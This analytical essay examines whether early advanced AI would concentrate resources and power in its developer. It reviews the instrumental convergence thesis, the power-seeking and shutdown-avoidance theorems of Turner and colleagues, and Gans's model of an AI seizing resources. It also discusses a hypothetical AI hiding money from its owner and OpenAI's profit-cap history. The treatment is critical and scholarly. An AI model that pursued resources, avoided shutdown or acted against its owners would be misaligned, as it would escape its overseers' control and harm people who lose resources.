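# Would early advanced AI concentrate resources and power in its developer?

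## What is being claimed, and what would count as concentration?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. The leading AI companies are trying to build it. One argument is that the first company to succeed would use the system to earn money, spend the money on more computers, and run more copies of the AI on them to earn even more, pulling further ahead of everyone else. If nothing interrupted this loop, the company would end up with a large share of the world's resources and of the power to decide what happens next.

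Proponents disagree about how far and how fast the loop would go, and whom it would favour. Skeptics reply that rivals copy the developer's advances, suppliers and customers keep much of the gain, and governments can tax, regulate or take over the developer. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

A developer is the company or project that builds and controls a frontier AI system, one of the most capable in existence at the time. Resources are income, physical capital, computing capacity, energy and materials. A developer that is short of money can still have substantial resources if it holds many chips.

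Power is the ability to get one's way despite the resistance of others, whether in a market or in politics. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use nearly the same definition, which they take from the sociologist Max Weber. He described power as the probability that one party to a relationship will carry out its will despite resistance. On Weber's account, power comes in degrees and is always over somebody in particular. For example, a company may dictate prices to its customers and still lose every dispute with the tax authority.

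Being first may bring a first-mover advantage, a time-limited lead that can fade or grow. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its originator to others by copying, trade, hiring, publication or theft, works against this advantage. If rivals would need a year to make a discovery themselves, its owner has a lead of at most a year. That lead shrinks to three months if an engineer takes the discovery to a competitor at that point.

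### The AI, the company and the country

"AI will concentrate power" can mean that the AI system gathers resources for its own goals, that the company that owns the system gathers them, or that the country hosting the company does. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Advanced AI could concentrate resources in an AI system, its developer or the developer's country, and a gain for one is not always a gain for the others. If an AI system moved money into accounts its owner could not see, the system would gain and the company would lose. If five American developers of equal size sold AI to the whole world, income would flow to the United States, but competition might leave none of the five with much profit. If one developer's AI did exactly what the executives asked, and the developer made far more profit than any rival, the company would gain. How much its country gained would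 depend on tax law and on where the shareholders lived.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for another. For example, a proof that a certain kind of artificial agent would seek resources does not establish that its owner would be able to keep them.

The literature often mentions companies and countries in the same phrase. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes "outgrowing the world" as something "a country or company" might do, and Stead and Hobbs write of a capability lead that "one country or lab" gradually gains. Grouping them does little harm when discussing a lead in capability, but it hides most of the difficulty a company would have in gaining control, because a country has an army, courts and a tax authority, while a company is subject to someone else's. Largely for that reason, *Paths to extreme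 power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives routes involving a company's leader a probability of only about 8 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for all routes together.

Power gained by the AI is also hard to separate from power gained by the people who control it. 80,000 Hours limits its profile to humans gaining power but acknowledges that many scenarios involve some of both.

Resources and power may also be held by different people within one company. Shareholders may collect the income while a handful of executives decide what the AI does. At present, those executives also need many people to cooperate with them. Amazon, for example, takes about 1.5 million people to run. The 80,000 Hours profile predicts that AI workforces will reduce this dependence, which would let a few people at the top do what now requires the consent, or at least the acquiescence, of a large staff.

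### Market share, world income and political control

What counts as concentration also depends on what is measured. Share of the AI market, share of world income or capital, and political control are different quantities, and an invented scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile involves all of them. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. By 2032 AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue, and Apex is pursuing a merger that would give the combined firm 60 per cent of the computing capacity used to train and run American AI. The president proposes to block the merger. AI systems built on Apex's architecture then forecast economic collapse, and the attempt to block the merger fails.

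The 60 per cent in this story is a market share. The tax revenue suggests a large share of national income, but that share belongs to AI companies as a group. Political control appears only when the government tries to stop the merger and fails. A working antitrust authority could have stopped it, and Apex would then have been a very large company facing a legal challenge.

Parts of the AI industry are already highly concentrated by market share. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity worldwide. But Nvidia and TSMC gained their positions by supplying developers, so their shares are poor evidence that whoever builds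 the best model comes to dominate. They may be evidence against this, since a developer that has to buy from a near-monopolist has less bargaining power. A large share of one market can also still be a small share of the world economy.

Wide access to AI does not rule out concentration either. Stead and Hobbs describe a case in which a developer makes its systems available to everyone but still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market is structured. This concentration would show up in a measure of income but not in a count of users.

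Political control has no standard unit of measurement, and definitions of extreme concentration set a high bar. For Stead and Hobbs, extreme concentration requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monopoly that legislators could still break up would not meet the third condition, even if its industry were the most concentrated in history. Many people would want to know about such a monopoly well before it met the full definition.

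### The distribution today

According to the 80,000 Hours profile, no country currently earns more than a quarter of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of all goods and services produced in a year), and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

The claim about countries is slightly off. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking based on International Monetary Fund forecasts from October 2026, puts US output at $32.64 trillion, about 25.5 per cent of the world total of roughly $128 trillion. China is second with $21.55 trillion, about 17 per cent. World Report Now's *GDP, current US$*, which uses World Bank data for 2025, puts the US share at about 26 per cent.

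Those figures convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity, the usual alternative, corrects for differences in prices, so that a haircut in Delhi counts for as much as the same haircut in Boston. On this measure the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* gives China 19.6 per cent of world output in 2025 and the United States 14.6 per cent, both well below a quarter, so the line about a quarter still holds. Market exchange rates better indicate what a country can buy abroad, including advanced chips, while purchasing power parity is closer to the volume of goods and services it produces. The United States has 4.3 per cent of the world's population, so its share of output is disproportionately large on both measures.

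The part about companies holds. 80,000 Hours divided Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by a world GDP of $110 trillion to get 0.6 per cent. *The Fortune Global 500 gets top-heavy—and more powerful than ever* (Brady, 2026) reports that Amazon has since replaced Walmart as the world's largest company by revenue. Amazon's sales were $717 billion in 2025, and Walmart's were $713.2 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to the Yicai article *亚马逊登顶世界500强，终结沃尔玛连续12年领跑纪录* (乐, 2026). The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output in 2025 as $118.2 trillion, so each company's revenue is still about 0.6 per cent of the total.

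Even 0.6 per cent overstates Walmart's share of the world economy, because revenue includes the money Walmart passes on to its suppliers, whereas GDP counts only the value that each business adds. Walmart's adjusted operating profit for the year was $31.1 billion, under 0.03 per cent of world output. Its contribution to GDP lies between the two figures, since value added includes wages as well as profit. The same caution applies to Fortune's statement that the 500 companies together take in more than a third of world GDP, because one company's sales are often another's costs, and adding up revenues counts them twice.

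So a developer would need revenue of about $1.2 trillion, two-thirds more than Amazon's, to reach even 1 per cent of world output by this generous method. Revenue equal to half of world output would be about 82 times Amazon's. Supporters of the strong form of the argument think a developer could grow that large because AGI would replace human labour across the economy, and 80,000 Hours estimates that labour costs are about half of world GDP.

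Wealth and political power are less evenly spread than these shares of output suggest. According to the profile, the three richest men have a combined fortune of around $1 trillion, while over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. The $1 trillion is a stock of assets and GDP is a yearly flow, so their ratio would mean little. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Power is therefore already concentrated within many states, but there are numerous states, and no company governs a major one.

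### Decisive strategic advantage

An older form of the worry was about conquest more than income. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to do as it liked. He introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to allow complete world domination.

The threshold for a decisive advantage depends on the state of the world at the time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. For example, only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949. It could wreck a foreign city with a single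 aircraft, but governing the country would still have taken armies, officials and years.

In the economic argument, a developer could become too rich for others to resist by selling a product that people want, without conquering anyone or breaking the law. RAND, an American research organisation, uses a term closer to this, "decisive economic advantage", for competition in which an early lead widens by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A slow route of this kind gives rivals and governments time to react, but less obvious reason to, because for much of that time the developer looks like any other successful company.

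### Five links

Set out in full, the economic argument is a chain, and it has to hold at every point:

1. Developers want to accumulate resources, or at least act as if they did.
2. One developer gets ahead of the others.
3. Its lead lasts or grows, in spite of diffusion.
4. The lead becomes income and capital, and suppliers, customers and competitors do not absorb most of the gain.
5. Income and capital become control, against the resistance of governments and everyone else with something to lose.

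People who find each step fairly plausible tend to make the mistake of finding the conclusion fairly plausible too. If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that all the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is about 17 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

One weak link can lower the probability of the whole argument as much as five middling ones. If four links are each 95 per cent likely to hold and the fifth is 20 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is about 16 per cent. A critic who accepted nearly everything in the argument but thought, say, that governments would almost certainly step in would reach about the same probability as somebody mildly sceptical of every link.

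The words "given that all the earlier ones have held" matter because a developer that has kept a large lead for years can charge high prices more easily than a typical developer can. The chance that a lead becomes income should therefore be estimated assuming the lead already exists. Multiplying the probabilities for typical developers would make the conclusion look less likely than it is.

A low product would also be evidence against only this route to concentrated power. Automation could shift income from workers to owners of capital in general without any developer being far ahead, and a government could take control of the leading AI projects by law. In either case, power might become very concentrated while the company that built the first AGI held little of it.

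## Does utility maximisation imply the accumulation of resources?

The motive in the economic argument could come from the AI itself. On this view, a sufficiently rational system will gather resources whatever its makers built it to do, so the wishes of the developer's executives hardly matter.

Williams (2025) argues in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* that if AGI arrived before decentralised collective intelligence, it would maximise its hold on energy, computation and knowledge and end up monopolising intelligence, because "rational agents compete for finite resources to ensure long-term viability". Decentralised collective intelligence is a network in which many people and machines solve problems together without a central controller. Williams thinks that whichever arrives first will lock itself in, and wants policy to favour the network.

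Williams cites only *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, for this premise. The rest of the support is mostly analogies to fortunes that compound, technologies that became standard because they came early, and arms races. Williams also gives three equations that are standard in other fields, but does not derive their quantities from anything about AI. Williams presents no data, but proposes simulations and historical studies that might test the idea.

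The equations alone do not establish the conclusion. In one, the share x of agents that cooperate changes at the rate x(1 − x)(C − D), where C is the payoff to cooperating and D the payoff to competing. If C and D are fixed, the strategy with the higher payoff eventually takes over from any mixed starting point, whichever came first. Order matters only if each strategy has a higher payoff when more agents already follow it, which Williams would have to show. Another equation sets the chance that a newcomer joins the AGI network equal to that network's share of all existing connections. If each newcomer adds one connection, a network that starts with 90 per cent of the connections has an expected share of 90 per cent from then on, so its early lead persists on average but does not grow into a monopoly.

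### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem that Williams leans on concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is usually stated with four axioms, or conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
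- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if it behaves as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

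These axioms require consistency. They don't assume finite resources, rivals or a need to survive. The same book also analyses games, in which players compete, but it takes the players' wants as given there too. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and such an AI could satisfy every axiom.

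Suppose an agent can have 100 units of some resource for certain, or an even chance of 1,000 units or nothing. If its utility equals the number of units it holds, the gamble has an expected utility of 500 and the certain option has a utility of 100, so it gambles. An agent that wants 100 units and has no use for more would get a utility of only 100 from winning, so it values the gamble at 50 and refuses. Both agents are rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The choice depends on how many units the agent has a use for. An agent satisfied at 150 units values the gamble at 75 and refuses it, and an agent satisfied at 300 values it at 150 and accepts.

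So the citation does not support the claim. As a utility maximiser gains resources, its utility may rise, stop rising at some point or fall.

It is also unclear that advanced AI would obey the axioms. The usual argument that it would is that inconsistent agents lose money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a dollar for each swap, and after three swaps it would be back where it started and three dollars poorer. Training or competition would then eliminate such agents. Tarsney doubts this argument and cites critical appraisals by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. One problem is that an agent can violate completeness, by being unable to rank some pairs of options, and still avoid sure losses if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that advanced AI maximises some utility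 function or other.

### Resources as a means

A better argument is that an AI would want resources as a means to other ends. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which he presented at a conference on AGI. He expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These included self-improvement, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources.

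Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's microeconomics. The drive for resources needs a further premise, that energy, matter and computing capacity are useful for nearly any goal. This is plausible, because a chess program can search more moves with more computers, and a medical one can test more drugs. But Omohundro allows that designers may counteract these drives, while Williams cites him for an outcome much closer to inevitable.

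Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving them would raise the agents' chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

Critics dispute the inference that an agent will pursue resources because they would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that being a billionaire might help with many of his ends, but says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what it would take to get it and on the alternatives. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it,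 because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered do not lead to the frightening conclusions.

Some people reply that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this reply relies on an unstated assumption about the AI's desires. That is only partly right, because the risk of failing and the time a task takes depend on ability as well as desire. If an AI could run a second copy of itself to earn money while the first kept working on its main task, it would give up much less than Gallow would by going into business.

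Giving an AI a limited goal does not guarantee that it will want limited resources either. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans discusses Bostrom's case of an AI whose goal is to make one million paperclips. The AI can never be certain that it has made them, so it makes a few more to be safe. If the goal is exactly one million, it keeps recounting and builds better counting equipment. Each step makes success very slightly more likely, so an AI that cares about nothing else keeps going. Caring even slightly about waste, or about people who need the metal, would give it a reason to stop. Whether it keeps accumulating resources therefore depends on what else it cares about, which the axioms don't specify.

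Thorstad mainly argues against the stronger claim that AI would seek power to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. The economic argument depends on the much weaker claim that AI would accumulate resources. If an AI acquired a tenth of the world's capital through lawful trade, it would not have disempowered humanity in this way, but resources would be extraordinarily concentrated. Thorstad's objections therefore count less against the economic argument.

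### The power-seeking theorems

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's argument intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to formalise it. In their model, the world is divided into regions, and an agent allocates resources among them under particular rules. Tarsney objects that a model with such specific assumptions gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

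*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known results. It models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state it visits. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much of this discounted reward as possible.

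Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To find the power of a state s, they take the reward functions that the agent might have, work out the largest total V(s) that it could collect from s under each of them, and average. They subtract R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over that, and rescale the result so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

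POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Their small example has a starting point with three exits. Two lead to separate rooms that the agent cannot leave, and the third leads to shutdown, a single state with no way out. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay, and the left-hand room has one, although the agent can also move back and forth there. Every reward function that makes going left better than going right has a partner that makes going right better, produced by swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms. Some reward functions that favour the right have no partner that favours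 the left. Similarly, reward functions that favour shutdown can be paired with ones that favour avoiding it.

The general theorems extend this pairing. If one choice opens up a copy of everything that another offers, and some technical conditions hold, then for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings of its rewards favour the first choice as the second. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The two-room example has four places to stay, including shutdown. A random reshuffling gives shutdown the highest reward one time in four, so avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least three-quarters of the reshufflings. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in a larger environment, such as the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

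Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the whole state, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. From these they extrapolate to the conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources, to the detriment of others, and the economic argument depends on that conjecture.

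Thorstad objects to the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, we can easily remedy the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland. If we instead say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. The result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and an actual AI has no reason to respect those divisions.

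Thorstad also asks why it matters what an agent would do if someone reshuffled its values. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most reshufflings of those values would lead to a different choice, but they describe different agents. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he does not think he has those values by mere luck. Training likewise selects an AI's values, however imperfectly, rather than drawing them at random.

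Turner and colleagues partly concede this point by noting that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. How well designers succeed depends on their training methods, which a theorem about reshuffled rewards can't tell us about. Thorstad's own evidence on that question comes from GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, but a chatbot's answer about a hypothetical is weak evidence of how an AI would act if it had a budget and a laboratory.

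### Random desires

Gallow tests the convergence thesis under favourable assumptions. He grants that a superintelligent agent has desires and that, without careful design, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires, so that no outcome is more likely than another to please the agent. In a one-off choice between any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. For example, it is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as seizing it.

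This result is limited because it concerns one-off choices, where the agent has no later chance to use what it has gathered, and resources are valuable mainly for later use. Gallow's results about sequences of choices are more relevant. He finds that agents with unknown goals tend to prefer acts that may bring more choices later. For example, suppose an agent sees five prizes, one per day, and each day may either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If its desires are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it will usually wait.

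Gallow warns against reading this as a bias towards resources or survival. An agent may face a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if it survives. All else being equal, the bias favours the roulette, since more decisions lie in that direction. Gallow finds two other biases. Agents with random desires tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance, and in many decisions they are more likely to keep their current desires than to change them. (Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

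These biases can conflict. In a reply to a critic of the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow acknowledged that agents are somewhat biased towards power-seeking plans because there are more of them, but also somewhat biased against such plans because their results are less predictable. He said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

Tarsney, partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, tries to defend what is right in the idea. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about, and a wider set means more power. Some gains widen the set in every direction, so that the agent can shift the odds a little further towards any outcome. Tarsney proves that every expected utility maximiser strictly prefers such a gain, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, and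 would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Money, energy and computing capacity might widen an agent's options in this way, though Tarsney admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

This result avoids the objection about counting because it holds whatever preferences an agent has, not just for most reshuffled preferences. But it rarely applies, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

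His proof compares two similar-looking options for an agent facing four possible outcomes. The agent could rule out one outcome and make the other three equally likely, or it could raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest would rule that one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that loves one outcome and finds the others worthless would raise its probability, which gives the agent an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

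The prediction becomes stronger as an agent gets closer to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every utility maximiser would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt meant giving up a great deal. In a world of many competing powers, much like today's, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so the thesis may predict little. The first link in the economic argument therefore depends partly on the later ones. An AI with a large and lasting lead would have more reason to accumulate resources than one with many equals, so anyone estimating how likely an AI is to have this motive has to say how large a lead they are assuming.

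I think the original claim is right only that a capable AI with goals in the world will usually have some use for more resources, and will take them if they are easy to get and taking them has no other drawbacks. How much it would give up for them, and when it would stop, depends on goals that come from training. The theorems don't give an amount, nor do they establish that the AI's gain would be someone else's loss. Power in Tarsney's sense can be shared, as when friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested. It becomes partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

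### Gans's jungle

Gans approaches the question as an economist, asking what an AI would have to give up to take resources. He starts from the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (2007), in which nobody trades and the strong take from the weak. Humans range in strength from 0 to 1, and each begins with some resources. Exercising power uses up no resources, and humans cannot form coalitions. Gans adds one AI, which starts with nothing and wants to make paperclips.

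If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, the only equilibrium is one where it takes all of them. Gans rightly calls the proof trivial, since the assumptions already contain the conclusion. He then relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

An AI that makes paperclips from steel has no use for wood. To use more kinds of material, it would have to spend resources on research. It would keep doing so until one more unit of resources spent on research made only one more unit usable, or until it could use everything there is.

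The AI must also spend c(y) to reach strength y, and it can then take everything held by people weaker than y. It stops when the next stronger person's holdings are worth no more than the extra spending needed to overcome that person. If they are worth more at every level, it continues until it has everything.

To illustrate the condition, suppose everybody holds the same amount and total resources are 1. If reaching strength y uses up y²/4 in resources, each further increase uses up less than it gains, even near y = 1. The AI therefore goes all the way to y = 1, uses up 0.25 and keeps 0.75. If reaching strength y uses up y² instead, the AI stops at y = 0.5, where it gains 0.5, uses up 0.25 and keeps 0.25. Going on to y = 1 would use up the entire 1 that it would gain. The AI values paperclips equally in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because gaining power takes more resources in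 the second.

The AI must also have enough resources for each step. It can use only what it has already taken from weaker people, so the first step must require none. An AI might therefore never be able to overpower a rich opponent, even if it would profit from doing so, because the people weaker than that opponent hold too little.

Gans also gives a reason why even an AI that could profit from power might not seek it. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. A paperclip AI that wanted power would have to switch on such a specialist. The specialist would pursue power rather than paperclips, and it would become stronger than its creator, so it would take the creator's resources. The paperclip AI foresees that it would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist switched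 off. It would still switch on research AIs, because they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them.

Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could get the specialist to hand over the resources when it had finished, because the specialist could never be sure that its creator needed no more power and would keep accumulating it just in case.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that self-improvement means creating a separate agent with a different goal. Gans acknowledges that the problem would return if an integrated AI could grow more powerful while holding itself to its original goal. It would also return if an AI could reliably give its own goal to a successor. Whether an AI can do this is a technical question, and anyone who thinks humans will solve it for AI should expect a superintelligence to be able to solve it too.

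The case in which the AI takes everything also rests on fragile assumptions. One is that people don't form coalitions, so the AI only has to be stronger than the strongest single person. In a real country it would face police, courts and an army, which exist because weaker people act together.

Self-restraint would not prevent accumulation either. Gans concludes that a self-regulating AI would gain resources only through voluntary trade and that humans therefore "cannot be made worse off". But a voluntary trade can hurt people who take no part in it. If an AI offers to do accounts for a tenth of an accountant's fee, the AI and the client both gain, and the accountant loses the client. An AI could become very rich this way without taking anything by force.

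### From the AI's resources to the developer's

Even if an AI did accumulate vast resources, its developer would not necessarily benefit. Gans defines a control problem as a case where the AI's interests differ from those of whoever switches it on, it wants more resources than that person and everyone weaker hold, and it becomes stronger than that person. Whoever switched on the AI then loses control of all their resources. If the developer switched it on, the developer would be among those who lose resources in the scenario where the AI accumulates the most.

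The developer gains only if at least one of those conditions fails. If the AI has modest wants, its own drive for resources will not make anyone rich, although the developer could still sell its work. If the developer stays stronger than the AI, perhaps because the state enforces laws that treat the AI as property, the developer can keep what the AI earns, as a factory owner keeps what the machines produce. If the AI shares the developer's interests, it will accumulate as much as the developer wants.

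An AI that its developer controls can gather resources without an instrumental drive to do so, because executives who want money can tell it to earn some. If they rent it out instead, it will pursue the customers' goals, and the developer may receive little more than the fee. In both cases, how hard the AI works to enrich its developer depends mainly on what the company's leaders want.

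## Do developers pursue advanced AI in order to accumulate capital?

The economic argument depends only on companies gathering resources, whether or not their executives are greedy. A company that wants money to cure diseases has to gather it, as does one that wants to pay dividends. Motive matters later, once the company has enough for its purpose or could make more only by betraying that purpose. A developer's legal duties, owners and conduct are mainly evidence of what it would do in those situations.

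### OpenAI's charter and the profit cap

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also expected to need substantial resources. OpenAI promised in the charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, which is a very unusual commitment for a company.

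A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. OpenAI said it wanted to raise capital and offer staff something like start-up equity while still serving its mission. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. Any returns above the limit would belong to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, these would be far more than it owed to investors and staff.

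OpenAI's cap on investor profits was looser than it sounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor, and cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

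The cap also restrained only the investors, not OpenAI. If OpenAI had earned trillions of dollars, most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled it, so one organisation would still have held both the resources and the control. The nonprofit would have had a legal duty to spend the money on its mission, which matters, but OpenAI still designed the cap on the assumption that it would accumulate enormous wealth, and tried to settle in advance who would own it.

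### A definition of AGI in dollars

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it licensed some to pay for building AGI.

The two companies therefore needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. Willison, a programmer who has traced the history of this clause, cites a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about a 2023 agreement between them. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

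Under this definition, a system that was good at selling advertisements and useless at everything else might count as AGI. The financial threshold protected the investors' returns. Microsoft's rights depended on AGI not having been reached, and without a number OpenAI might have ended them just by announcing that AGI had arrived. The threshold is evidence of what the investors wanted and how badly OpenAI needed them, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers were trying to build.

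The definition no longer applies. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause. According to The Decoder, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI (2026) presented the new terms as a simplification. Quartz (2026) gives a more commercial reason, citing a report that OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, complained in an internal memo that the old terms made it harder to reach business customers.

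The new terms also make it harder for OpenAI to keep its best technology to itself. Under the 2019 arrangement, Microsoft's commercial role did not extend to AGI. Under the new terms, unless the full contract contains exceptions, Microsoft, which competes with OpenAI for business customers, will have a licence to whatever OpenAI puts into its models and products for the next six years.

### The terms in force at OpenAI

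In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would remove its profit cap. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. He also wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone would require hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

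Altman's point about dominance is a weak reason to remove the cap. If many developers compete, hardly any investor will make 100 times their money, so the cap costs them almost nothing. If one developer dominates, the cap limits returns as its designers intended. The need to raise money better explains the cap's removal, since investors will pay more for shares that keep a small chance of an enormous return.

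The change took effect in October 2025, when the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then owned 26 per cent, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47 per cent. All of them hold ordinary shares, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirms that no cap remains.

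Suppose an investor paid $1 billion for a stake that earned $300 billion. Under a cap of 100 times, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $200 billion. Without the cap, the investor keeps it all. If the stake earned only $5 billion, the cap would have made no difference. So OpenAI removed a limit that would have mattered only if it became extremely profitable, which is the case the economic argument is about.

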